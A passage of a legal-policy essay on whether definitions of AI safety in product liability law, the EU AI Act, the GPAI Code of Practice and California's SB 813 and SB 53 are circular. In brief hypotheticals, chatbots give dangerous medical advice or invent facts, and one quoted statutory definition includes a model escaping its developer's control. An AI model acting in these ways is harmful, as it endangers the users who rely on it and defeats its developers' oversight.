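Product liability law has a different answer to Leveson's question, based on the public's expectations. The EU's Product Liability Directive 2024/2853, which expressly covers software, treats a product as defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that EU or national law requires. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. So as of October 2026, no court has decided a case under it. The relevant rulings concern the 1985 directive it replaces, which also uses the phrase "entitled to expect" and still governs older products.

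The legal scholar Jane Stapleton has long called this test circular. She argues that a definition of "defective" should tell us how much safety people are entitled to, and this one only restates the question. Suppose a chatbot advises a user to stop taking his heart medication. To decide whether the chatbot is defective, a judge must ask whether users are entitled to expect safer advice, and "entitled" seems to mean only that they would have a good claim if they didn't get it.

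Courts have replied by treating the entitlement as an objective standard based on facts about the product. In *Boston Scientific* (2015), a case about pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, the EU's Court of Justice considered the product's purpose, its objective properties and the needs of its users. Patients who depend on such a device are entitled to expect a high level of safety. The court held that when devices in a series have a potential defect, a judge may treat each one as defective without proof that it was faulty. A judge can establish facts of this kind without first deciding what safety people are entitled to expect, so the test is not circular.

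They still leave judges a lot of discretion. In a 2001 case on blood infected with hepatitis C, the English High Court found the blood defective even though no test could have detected the infection at the time, because the public had not accepted the risk. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), about an artificial hip that fractured after three years, another judge of that court read the same phrase differently. He was willing to consider whether a risk was avoidable, gave weight to the product's compliance with safety standards, and found no defect. Stapleton's criticism is therefore reasonable as a complaint about vagueness, since two careful judges can know everything about a product and still disagree about what its users were entitled to expect.

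The new directive narrows the gap by listing more circumstances for a judge to consider, including a product's ability to keep learning after release, cybersecurity requirements and safety recalls. Unlike the 1985 text, it also treats a product as defective if it falls short of the safety required by law, whatever anyone expected. This helps only as far as the law that sets the requirement is definite, and the EU's AI Act itself refers to residual risk "judged to be acceptable".

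### Do rulings create the expectations they rely on?

Public expectations raise another, empirical worry about circularity. Even if these expectations are facts that a court can discover, the court's own rulings may have produced them. People would then expect whatever judges had told them to expect, and judges would cite those expectations to justify the next ruling. Any ruling would confirm itself, much as the definition of G in revision theory confirms whatever we first guess about Plato.

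American privacy law is the best place to look for this effect, because its courts have relied on expectations for more than half a century. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), FBI agents had attached a listening device to the outside of a public telephone booth. Justice Harlan proposed the test that later courts adopted, under which a person is protected against such a search if he actually expected privacy and society is prepared to recognise that expectation as reasonable. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), federal agents had pointed a thermal imager at a man's house to detect the lamps he was using to grow marijuana. Justice Scalia remarked that the test "has often been criticized as circular, and hence subjective and unpredictable". The Court kept the test but added a firmer rule for the home. Using technology to learn what would otherwise have required physical entry is a search, at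 least if the technology is "not in general public use".

Matthew Kugler and Lior Strahilevitz tested the premise behind the criticism in *The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity* (2017). They used *Riley v. California*, a unanimous Supreme Court decision of June 2014 that police generally need a warrant to search the mobile phone of someone they have arrested. The decision changed the law, surprised many observers and received wide news coverage, so if any ruling could shift expectations, this one should have. Kugler and Strahilevitz surveyed census-weighted samples of US citizens about the privacy people expected in the contents of their phones. They ran the survey just before the decision, just after it, and again one and two years later.

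Expectations rose slightly in the first days, but only among the roughly 40 percent of respondents who said they had heard of the decision. A year later expectations were back to their level before the ruling, and they were still there after two years. Kugler and Strahilevitz conclude that the feared circle barely exists, because ordinary people do not follow the courts closely enough for rulings to have a lasting effect on what they expect.

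*Riley* is one decision about phones and cannot settle the matter for every field. People had owned mobile phones for years before *Riley* and had firm views about them, whereas many have little settled idea of how often an AI system should be allowed to fail. Still, few rulings on defective software will get as much publicity as *Riley* did, so when judges consult the public's expectations of safety, their own decisions are unlikely to have shaped those expectations.

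Companies may have more influence than courts. The *Kyllo* rule gives less protection once a device is in general use, and safety standards could weaken in a similar way if hundreds of millions of people grew used to assistants that invent facts. Those assistants would then pass a test based on what people actually expect, because they had lowered expectations. But if the test is what people are *entitled* to expect, the word "entitled", which critics single out as circular, allows a court to find that the public has put up with too little and to hold a whole industry's normal practice defective.

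## The EU AI Act: following the definitions to their end

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on two groups: "high-risk" AI systems, which are used in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices or in sensitive areas such as recruitment and policing, and "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the most powerful of the models behind chatbots and agents. A provider (roughly, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market) has to follow definitions that refer to further definitions to find out whether its system belongs to either group and how safe it then has to be. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, changed some of these definitions. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the changes.

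### Systemic risk and a moving frontier

Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to such things as public health and security, and it must be able to spread at scale. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in "the most advanced" general-purpose models. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model by the range of tasks it can perform, with no mention of risk, and it does not define "most advanced". Substituting each definition into the one before never leads back to "systemic risk", so this is not a reference loop. But the definitions end in a ranking of models instead of a description of what a dangerous one can do.

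The most advanced model always matches itself, so at least one model would have high-impact capabilities even if every model on the market were harmless. A dangerous model can also drop out of the category without changing. Suppose the best model of 2025 can break into six of ten test networks, and the best model of 2027 can break into all ten. By 2027 the older model no longer matches the most advanced ones, so Article 3(64) no longer covers its capabilities and Article 3(65) no longer covers its risks, although criminals can still use it to break into the same six networks.

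Article 51, which Holistic AI's *Classification of General-Purpose AI Models as General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces in full, ties this ranking to something firmer. A model has systemic risk if an evaluation with appropriate technical tools finds high-impact capabilities, or if the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes high-impact capabilities once training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. This number is an independent anchor, because an engineer can apply it without knowing which models are the most advanced or what a systemic risk is. A common rule of thumb allows six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. For a model with 400 billion parameters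 and 15 trillion tokens, this gives

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵

which is over the threshold. A model with 70 billion parameters and the same training text would need about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is under it. The true total may be higher, since *Recital 111*, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, also counts the computation spent on generating synthetic data and on fine-tuning.

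Companies plan their computing budgets well in advance, so they usually know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold. *Recital 112* relies on this when it gives them two weeks to notify the Commission. It also lets a provider try to show that its model "exceptionally does not present systemic risks". Crossing the threshold is therefore evidence of systemic risk, but a model that crosses it may not belong in the systemic-risk category.

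As the best models improve, a model can exceed the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations without meeting its definition of high-impact capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model widely believed to have exceeded the threshold. By June 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI had counted more than 30. Many of those are now far behind the best models, yet the Act still presumes that their capabilities match. The provider of one such model could argue from Article 3(64) that its capabilities are no longer high-impact. If the Commission accepted the argument, the provider would shed its duties because competitors had released something more powerful, without anyone being safer as a result.

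Article 51 also requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Recital 111 mentions two reasons for a change, better algorithms and more efficient hardware, but they support opposite changes. Because better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less computation, a regulator worried about a particular capability would lower the threshold. A regulator who wanted to supervise only the leading models would raise it as more efficient hardware let more developers exceed it. The definition in Article 3(64) supports raising the threshold, because it concerns only the leading models, though the harms listed in Article 3(65) would better justify lowering it. So far the Commission has left it at 10²⁵.

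The other anchor is the Commission's power to designate a model, which it can use on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The criteria in Annex XIII include the size and quality of the training data, the number of users, and the model's autonomy and access to tools. Designation resembles status by certificate, since the decision itself places the model in the category, but a designation can still be wrong. The Commission has to find capabilities or an impact "equivalent" to those of the leading models, the provider can ask it to reassess, and the EU's courts can annul a decision that misapplies the criteria. Designation may also be the only way to keep an older but widely used model in the category, because its number of users does not fall when a rival releases a better model.

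### High-risk because someone else must check it

Article 6(1) classifies an AI system as high-risk if it meets two conditions. The system must be a product covered by one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. The product must also be "required to undergo a third-party conformity assessment" under those laws. A *conformity assessment* is the procedure for showing that a product meets its legal requirements, and the third party is a body independent of the manufacturer. The system therefore counts as high-risk partly because the law demands an outside check, which seems backwards, since one would expect the law to demand the check because the system is risky.

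The Act's definition of conformity assessment makes the problem look worse. Article 3(20) defines it as the process of demonstrating that a system meets the Act's requirements for "a high-risk AI system". If we put that definition into Article 6(1), a system is high-risk when its product needs an outside check against requirements that apply only to high-risk systems. To classify its door controller, a lift manufacturer would already have to know whether the controller was high-risk.

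The rest of Article 6(1) removes the circularity, because it refers to the assessment that a product needs "pursuant to the Union harmonisation legislation listed in Annex I". EU laws on lifts and pressure equipment required such assessments long before the AI Act. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, adopt this reading without discussing the glossary. They take their definition of conformity assessment from the Commission's general handbook on product law, where the term covers any "specified requirements relating to a product".

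The chain ends in product law. EU legislators choose among eight families of assessment procedure, called modules A to H. Under module A the manufacturer checks its own product, which the handbook reserves for simple products that present a low risk to the public. Most of the other modules involve a notified body, an organisation designated by a member state to carry out assessments. A door controller's status thus depends on a judgement legislators made about lifts, based on their complexity and the consequences of failure. That judgement could be mistaken, but it does not depend on the AI Act. The Omnibus also tied the condition more closely to safety, so an outside check no longer counts if a product needs it only because it might, for example, interfere with radio signals.

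The case is harder when manufacturers can choose the procedure. The laws on toys and machinery allow self-assessment under module A for certain products if the manufacturer follows *harmonised standards*, technical standards written by European standards bodies at the Commission's request. If choosing module A meant that a product was no longer "required" to have a third-party assessment, manufacturers could choose their own risk class. According to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*, some companies had hoped for that interpretation. In its draft, the Commission rejects it and treats self-assessment under mandatory standards as equivalent to an outside check.

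The Commission's position is well supported for toys, because a recital in the new Toys Safety Regulation expressly states that the manufacturer's choice of procedure should not affect the classification. The draft applies the same reasoning to machinery, where the support is weaker because a manufacturer with a lawful alternative is not obviously "required" to use a third party. The guidelines cannot settle the point. Their introductory part, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), acknowledges that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation closed on 23 June 2026, and no final version seems to have appeared by the end of November.

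The definition of "safety component" has changed. Under both the old and new versions, a component qualifies if it "fulfils a safety function" or if its failure endangers people's health and safety or property. The old version did not explain what a safety function was. According to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), this left providers unsure and risked classifying too many systems as high-risk. In the new version, a component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property.

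Article 3(12) defines intended purpose as the use that the provider intends, as stated in its own instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. This half of the definition therefore depends on the provider's own words, and a company could try to escape it by writing "comfort" instead of "safety". The other half prevents this. The Omnibus excludes systems used solely for non-safety purposes such as convenience or efficiency, but it brings back any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. The Commission gives the example of AI that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance. Its stated purpose is to save energy, but it is a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide or an explosion. The rules for systems in products apply from 2 August 2028, so no manufacturer has yet had to test this.

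### Who judges that the remaining risk is acceptable?

For high-risk systems, Article 9 requires measures that reduce residual risk, the risk left after precautions, to a level that "is judged to be acceptable". The Article does not specify who makes this judgment, but the Act makes providers responsible for meeting its requirements, so the provider judges first. For most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, the provider also carries out the conformity assessment, so the same company develops and certifies the system.

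Article 9 requires the provider to eliminate or reduce risks as far as is technically feasible. The provider must also test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", so it cannot lawfully set the thresholds after seeing the results. But under Article 9(3), the article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Read literally, this excludes a hazard that nobody knows how to reduce, however serious.

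None of this establishes how much risk is too much. The engineering standards discussed earlier at least refer to the values of society, while Article 9 has only the word "acceptable". A harmonised standard could set the level. Under Article 40, a system that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are preparing a risk management standard, prEN 18228. According to DIN, the German standards body, the draft requires providers to set "objective criteria for risk acceptability" but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". ISO 14971, the international risk management standard for medical devices, takes the same approach in almost the same words.

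The Act therefore depends on the standard, which depends on the provider's own criteria. According to the abstract in StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management (CEN/CENELEC JTC21)*, the draft applies this process to fundamental rights as well as health and safety. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. Before testing, it decides to accept a gap of up to 3 percentage points between the rates at which the software wrongly rejects women and men, and it then measures a gap of 2.5. A rival allows 10 points and measures 9. Both have set an objective criterion and met it, and the draft contains no figure that an assessor could use to show the rival that 10 points is too many.

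There is a good argument that the presumption would not protect the rival. Article 40 grants it only to the extent that a standard covers the requirement, and a standard that specifies no acceptable level of risk arguably doesn't cover the part of Article 9 about acceptability. The rival could use its certificate to show that it followed a sound process, but a national authority could still find the remaining risk unacceptable. No court has considered this argument, and none can soon, because the standard is not yet final and the high-risk rules will not apply before 2 December 2027.

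Work on the standards is late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines of April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard under the Act, EN 18286, covers providers' quality management systems. It became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, and gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, which requires such a system. It does not settle what Article 9 means by "acceptable". iTeh's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a summary page on the draft risk-management standard, lists 30 March 2027 as the expected publication date.

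Objections to the draft's silence on risk levels might not change the first edition. As a temporary measure, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to let AI standards skip the usual final vote after a favourable consultation and to hold any comments for the next version. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman announced a request for more openness about how these standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Openness matters more here than for most technical documents because the committees that write the standards include people from the industry that must comply with them.

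In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016), the leading case on the legal force of harmonised standards, the Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once its reference appears in the Official Journal, even though a private body wrote it. The Court can therefore interpret it. The Irish builder had used crushed stone from Irish Asphalt under the floors of a youth centre in Dublin. The stone contained pyrite, which swelled and cracked the building, and repairs cost about €1.5 million. The builder sued under Irish sale-of-goods law, and the dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard for such stone.

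If the same holds for the AI Act, a standard like prEN 18228 would make the provider's power to set its own criteria part of EU law. But the Court also held that an Irish judge deciding whether the stone was of merchantable quality did not have to presume that products meeting the standard were fit for use. The case arose under an older law on construction products, so it applies to AI only by analogy. If the analogy holds, a buyer could still prove in court that goods with a valid certificate of conformity were bad.

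The AI Act does not treat compliance as proof of safety. Under Article 82, a national authority that finds a high-risk system compliant but still a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must require the company responsible to address the risk. Until an authority intervenes, however, the provider's judgement alone determines whether the system is treated as safe.

### Acceptance criteria in the Code of Practice

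Providers of general-purpose models have no harmonised standards to follow. As of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any, according to European Parliament Research. The Commission instead points providers to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that independent experts drew up and that appeared in July 2025. Providers can use the code to demonstrate compliance, but following it does not create a presumption of conformity.

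The code's Safety and Security chapter, which covers models with systemic risk, requires each provider to write its own criteria for accepting a risk. For the most serious kinds of risk, these criteria are tiers based mainly on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and the provider's model must not yet have reached at least one of them. A provider might set one tier for a model that can find known flaws in a small company's network and a higher one for a model that can take over a well-defended network unaided. The provider must then add a safety margin for errors in its tests and may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable.

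Providers set this standard themselves, but they must also justify how their tiers ensure that the risks are acceptable. That requirement would make no sense if "acceptable" just meant "below the tiers", so a provider's criteria can be wrong. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, could tell a provider that its top tier is far too high. But the code gives no standard for acceptable risk apart from the provider's criteria, so the AI Office would have to use its own view of how much risk society should bear.

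Much of the checking also takes place inside the company. The code's Commitment 8 requires a provider to assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance (European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026). Separating these roles is useful because it gives someone the job of questioning a colleague's judgement, but they all answer to the same management. In an open letter reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), three civil society organisations complain that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to develop the capacity to verify such claims, including figures for computation and test results.

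### Safe because an earlier model was

The code has lighter requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A provider can claim this for one systemic risk at a time, under three conditions. The provider must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on quick, up-to-date tests of the relevant dangerous abilities, apart from a negligible margin of error. And the provider must not know of any difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that could materially increase the risk. The provider can then skip the independent external evaluation that the code would otherwise require for that risk.

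This has the structure of a recursive definition, like the rule for successive versions of a model discussed earlier. It explains one model's safety by another's, so whether it is circular depends on the base case. The code has two base cases. A model can serve as a reference if it has completed the code's full risk assessment, with its risks found acceptable and a report sent to the AI Office, or if it was already on the market when the chapter appeared in July 2025. In both cases the provider needs enough information about the reference model, and there must be no reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

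The second base case is a date, which anyone can check, but its only connection to safety is that people had used those models for a while without a catastrophe. Its practical effect is probably modest, because a new model cannot use this route if it is more dangerously capable than its reference model, and by late 2026 the models of mid-2025 are well behind the frontier. The comparison can also miss large differences in capability, because two models that each answer 99 of 100 questions correctly might perform very differently on harder questions that the test does not include.

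Small differences could also accumulate. The code allows a provider to disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk. Suppose each model in a series is 2 percent more capable than the one before it and serves as the reference for the next. After twenty steps, the last model is about 1.49 times as capable as the first (1.02²⁰), although no single comparison showed a material change. The code does not clearly rule out such a series, since a model that skipped external evaluation may still complete the provider's own assessment and become a reference.

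American medical device regulators have dealt with such chains for about fifty years. Under section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a manufacturer can sell most medium-risk devices after showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already lawfully on the market, called a predicate. The new device must have the same intended use. If its technology differs, the manufacturer must show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions of safety. The predicate may itself have qualified by comparison with an earlier device, and so on back to devices on sale before 28 May 1976, when the modern law took effect. The base case is again a date, because the FDA never reviewed most of those older devices for safety.

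In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court observed that the process focuses on "equivalence, not safety". The Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, concluded in 2011 that the FDA could not make the process a real evaluation of safety while the law required only equivalence to an earlier device. The Institute also saw no public-health crisis from unsafe devices, which suggests that relying on equivalence works tolerably well when the earlier devices are sound and the changes are small.

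Clearing a medical device because it is equivalent to an earlier one can let it reach patients without a randomised trial, as happened with the mesh that surgeons used to support women's pelvic organs. In *Trials of transvaginal mesh devices for pelvic organ prolapse* (2017), Heneghan, Goldacre and colleagues identified 61 mesh devices whose clearance ultimately relied on equivalence to two earlier products, Mersilene mesh and the ProteGen sling. They found no randomised trial of any of the 61 from before its clearance, and the first trials appeared a median of five years afterwards. Many women suffered chronic pain or injury when the mesh wore through tissue. In 2016 the FDA moved these implants into its high-risk class, which requires direct evidence of safety, and in 2019 it ordered the last of them off the market.

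The maker of the ProteGen sling withdrew it in 1999 after reports of complications. Later devices whose clearance traced back to it kept that clearance, because US law rules out a predicate only if the FDA has removed the device from the market or a court has found it unlawful. The European code is stricter. If a reference model loses its status, a provider that relied on it has six months to find another or to complete the parts of the assessment that it skipped. But a reference model loses its status only when someone has reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable, and the people best placed to find such grounds usually work for the company that would have to redo the assessment.

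## Laws that leave the standard to the developer or the certifier

American states have tried two ways of leaving AI safety standards to private parties. In one, a private certifier writes the standard and applies it to developers. In the other, each developer writes its own standard, and the state can fine it for not following that standard. California has tried both. Its bill on certifiers, SB 813, began with a definition that the legislature's staff called circular, and legislators rewrote it several times before the governor signed the bill in September 2026.

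### The certifier in SB 813

The 26 March 2025 version of State Senator Jerry McNerney's bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 813* (2025), would have created "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" (MROs), private bodies with the power to certify AI models and applications. The scheme had four steps.

1. A private body applied to the state's Attorney General with a plan for auditing developers and for dealing with particular dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.
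2. The Attorney General decided whether the plan "ensures acceptable mitigation of risk" from the models the body would certify. If it did, he designated the body as an MRO for three years.
3. The MRO certified that developers had exercised "heightened care" and followed best practices. It withdrew certification from any model that fell short of the requirements the MRO itself prescribed.
4. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the certificate was a defence to the victim's lawsuit, unless the claim was one of intentional misconduct.

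The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing that April, objected that the bill "defined circularly" what an MRO was. The bill defined an MRO as an entity "designated as an MRO by the Attorney General" that performs an MRO's functions.

By itself, this loop is about as harmless as defining a licensed driver as someone who holds a licence. Designation is a public act that anyone can look up, and another section of the bill listed what the Attorney General had to consider before designating anyone. The more serious problem is that this list covered the applicant's staff, the rigour of its methods and its independence from the AI industry, but didn't specify how much risk was acceptable. One item was the adequacy of the applicant's plan "to develop measurable standards", so the Attorney General could have designated an applicant that had no measurable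 standards yet, only a plan to write them.

The bill also forbade the Attorney General to modify a plan. Suppose an applicant proposes to certify any medical chatbot that gives dangerous advice in fewer than one in 200 test conversations, and the Attorney General thinks the figure should be one in 2,000. He could reject the whole plan but not correct the number. He might not even have been able to reject it if nobody better applied, because the bill told him to designate "one or more" MROs. A coalition of civil society groups, quoted in the committee's analysis, read this as requiring him to designate somebody even if no applicant met the minimum requirements.

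Under this version of SB 813, the Attorney General could revoke an MRO's designation if a model it had certified caused "a significant harm", such as an explosion or a death, which can be established without relying on the certificate. In the victim's lawsuit, however, the defence depended only on whether the model was certified at the time of the injury. Even a judge who thought the MRO had been wrong to certify the model would have had to allow the defence. For the victim, the bill therefore defined a safe model as a certified one.

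The Senate Judiciary Committee illustrated this with the example of a company that buys certified driving software, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on public streets anyway. One of the cars kills a pedestrian. Under the bill, the family could recover nothing from the company or the software's developer, and the only consequence would be that the MRO might lose its designation.

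### The case for the bill, and the case against it

Fathom, which sponsored the bill, and its academic supporters reasonably argued for giving the job to private experts because AI changes quickly, legislators can't foresee what the next model will do, and a specialist body can revise a standard faster than a state agency can. The bill's opening findings predicted "a race to the top". Senator McNerney's office presented the liability defence as legal protection that developers would get in return for meeting voluntary standards.

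The committee's staff agreed that independent evaluation was a good idea but thought developers would get too much in return for it. They suggested that greater trust from customers and government buyers might be enough of a reward. The staff expected certifiers to lower their standards to attract clients. They also expected companies that used certified software to avoid looking for its dangers, since a company that knew of a danger was easier to accuse of intentional misconduct.

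No MRO existed, so neither side had evidence about whether competition among MROs would raise or lower standards. But the incentives in the March text favour the committee's prediction, because a certificate from the most lenient MRO gave a developer the same defence in court as one from the strictest. A developer might still have preferred the strict MRO for its reputation, as companies sometimes choose a respected auditor, but it would have been paying extra for no additional legal protection.

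Fathom told the committee that probably only a handful of organisations, including itself, had the expertise to become MROs, so it had its own interest in the bill. The bill relied on each applicant to audit its own independence from the industry every year and report the result.

Business groups and the lawyers who sue them both criticised the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that it lacked objective criteria and asked what could replace phrases such as "acceptable mitigation of risk". The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that the defence was unnecessary because a company could already tell a court that it had followed an MRO's good standards, and that an injured person should be able to prove it if the standards were bad.

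In a statement quoted in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), Fathom later compared its proposal to the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes American accounting rules; the National Institute of Standards and Technology's cybersecurity frameworks; and the LEED scheme for environmentally friendly buildings. In each case, an expert body writes standards that others accept, but none has the combination of powers that caused the problem here. The accounting board doesn't audit companies' books, and a LEED certificate gives a building's owner no legal defence if the building collapses.

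### Five versions of one bill

| Version of SB 813 | Who writes the safety standard | Effect of a certificate or audit in an injury case |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | The certifier, in a plan the Attorney General cannot modify | A defence, except to claims of intentional misconduct |
| Amendments agreed in April 2025 | The certifier, subject to baseline rules from the Attorney General | A presumption that the developer took due care, which evidence can overcome |
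| January 2026 | The certifier, in a plan that a new state commission approves | None listed in the official summary |
| July 2026 | A seven-member state commission | Relevant, but not conclusive |
| Signed September 2026 | Nobody | Relevant, but not conclusive |

The April amendments dealt with the worst feature first by making a certificate create only a presumption of due care, and only for the developer. The company that put the defective driving software on the road would have had to defend itself in the ordinary way, and the family could have rebutted the developer's presumption with evidence that the software was carelessly made.

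The definition of the certifier took longer to change. The bill stalled in a Senate committee in May 2025 and returned the following January with a new name for MROs, "independent verification organizations" or IVOs. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, an IVO was now an organisation "designated as an IVO by the commission", a definition as circular as the original that changed only who made the designation. IVOs would certify models that met "the requirements prescribed by the IVO", so the certifier still set the standard it applied. The Senate passed this version by 31 votes to 7.

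Only the Assembly's version of July 2026 took the standard away from the certifier. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) sets out two tiers. A minimum compliance standard would have tested whether a system met California law, and an advanced safety standard would have tested whether it went substantially beyond the minimum. A public commission would have published both. The committee's amendments required "objective and clearly defined criteria" for the advanced standard, including whether a system's level of risk was appropriate given its purpose, the people it affected, and the likelihood and severity of possible harms.

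"Appropriate" is no more definite than "acceptable", but the commission would have had to turn it into published criteria, and neither the developers nor the auditors would have made the final decision on them. The Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough to write standards for medicine, banking, transport and everything else. That is a fair objection to a small commission, and the committee suggested working groups to address it.

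Amendments on 24 August removed the commission and both tiers of standards from the bill. The Business Software Alliance (2026), an industry group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, welcomed the change the next day but still opposed the bill. By then the bill was much less contentious among legislators. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records an Assembly vote of 67 to 6 on 30 August, and no senator voted against the final text.

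### What California signed

The law the governor signed on 9 September 2026, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines an IVO as an AI auditor that a state agency has designated "as having demonstrated expertise" in assessing AI risks and choosing the methods for doing so. The definition still includes the designation, but the designation now depends on expertise. Whether an organisation has that expertise doesn't depend on the agency's decision, so the agency can make a mistake and a critic can point it out. By the start of 2028 the agency must publish its criteria for designation. It must also develop procedures for revoking a designation, for instance when an IVO has a conflict of interest. An IVO may charge the companies it assesses, but the fee can't depend on the result.

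The law sets no standard of safety. IVOs propose their own benchmarks and methods when they apply, and the Business Software Alliance pointed out that the bill gave no criteria for whether those methods are technically sound. The law offsets this by attaching very few consequences to the outcome. No developer has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. The agency must also post a statement that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system, which partly guards against people reading "assessed by a state-designated organisation" as "safe".

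If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A company whose chatbot told a patient to double his dose could show the court a clean audit, and the patient's lawyer could reply that the auditor never tested medical questions. The clause probably changes little, since it is close to what the Consumer Attorneys described as existing law when they opposed the bill in 2025.

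The clause applies to an audit performed under "a standard identified under this chapter", but the chapter doesn't specify who identifies a standard or how. It requires the agency to "identify and consider" existing standards when it writes its criteria for IVOs, and to convene working groups on "the identification of standards". Arguably, even a standard that the agency considered and rejected has been identified. The Business Software Alliance raised this problem before the vote, but the signed text doesn't resolve it, so the courts would have to.

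The companion law, AB 1405, regulates auditors more generally. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 2029 nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the state. Registered auditors may not seek a job with a company while auditing it, or audit a company in which they have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. Members of the public can report misconduct through the registry's website, and a violation can lead to removal from the registry.

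The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* analyzes the bill's original version, which defined a "covered audit" as one conducted under a state statute that requires an audit of an AI system. In July 2026, the same committee noted that California had never enacted such a requirement, so the definition, though neither circular nor vague, covered no audits at that point. SB 813 as signed uses a broader definition, under which a covered AI audit assesses the internal controls that a system needs "for compliance with state law". What such an audit can establish therefore depends on state law, which for the most powerful models mainly requires developers to follow rules they have written themselves.

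### Frameworks that developers write

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), became law on 29 September 2025. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe how the developer approaches a list of subjects, including the thresholds it uses to recognise dangerous capabilities, its precautions when a model reaches them, its cybersecurity and its use of outside assessors.

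The statute defines some terms itself, so a developer can't avoid its duties by defining them more narrowly. A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage to property. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

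These anchors determine which harms the framework must cover, but the statute doesn't limit how much risk of those harms a developer may accept. One developer could accept a yearly chance of catastrophe a hundred times higher than its rival does, and neither would break the law if both followed their frameworks. The European Code of Practice also leaves this choice to providers, but it requires them to justify why the level they choose is acceptable.

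A developer breaches SB 53 if it fails to publish or follow its own framework, makes a materially false or misleading statement about following it, or fails to report a serious safety incident. Only the Attorney General can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company covered and far less for the largest.

Because the law punishes departures from the framework, it gives a developer a reason to promise little. A commitment such as "We will not release a model that scores above 40 on test T until our filter blocks 99 percent of attacks" is easy to break, and a prosecutor can easily prove that it was broken. Both are harder with "We will apply mitigations appropriate to the risk." Publication gives developers a reason to promise more, since customers, journalists and rival companies can compare frameworks and notice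 an empty one. Still, a company with a careful lawyer will at least consider how each number in its framework could be used against it in a complaint.

New York's RAISE Act originally had a standard set by the state. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited a developer from deploying a model if that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", with critical harm defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. "Unreasonable" is vague, and companies would have disputed its meaning. But a court applying that standard could have found a model too dangerous even if its developer had followed its own protocol exactly.

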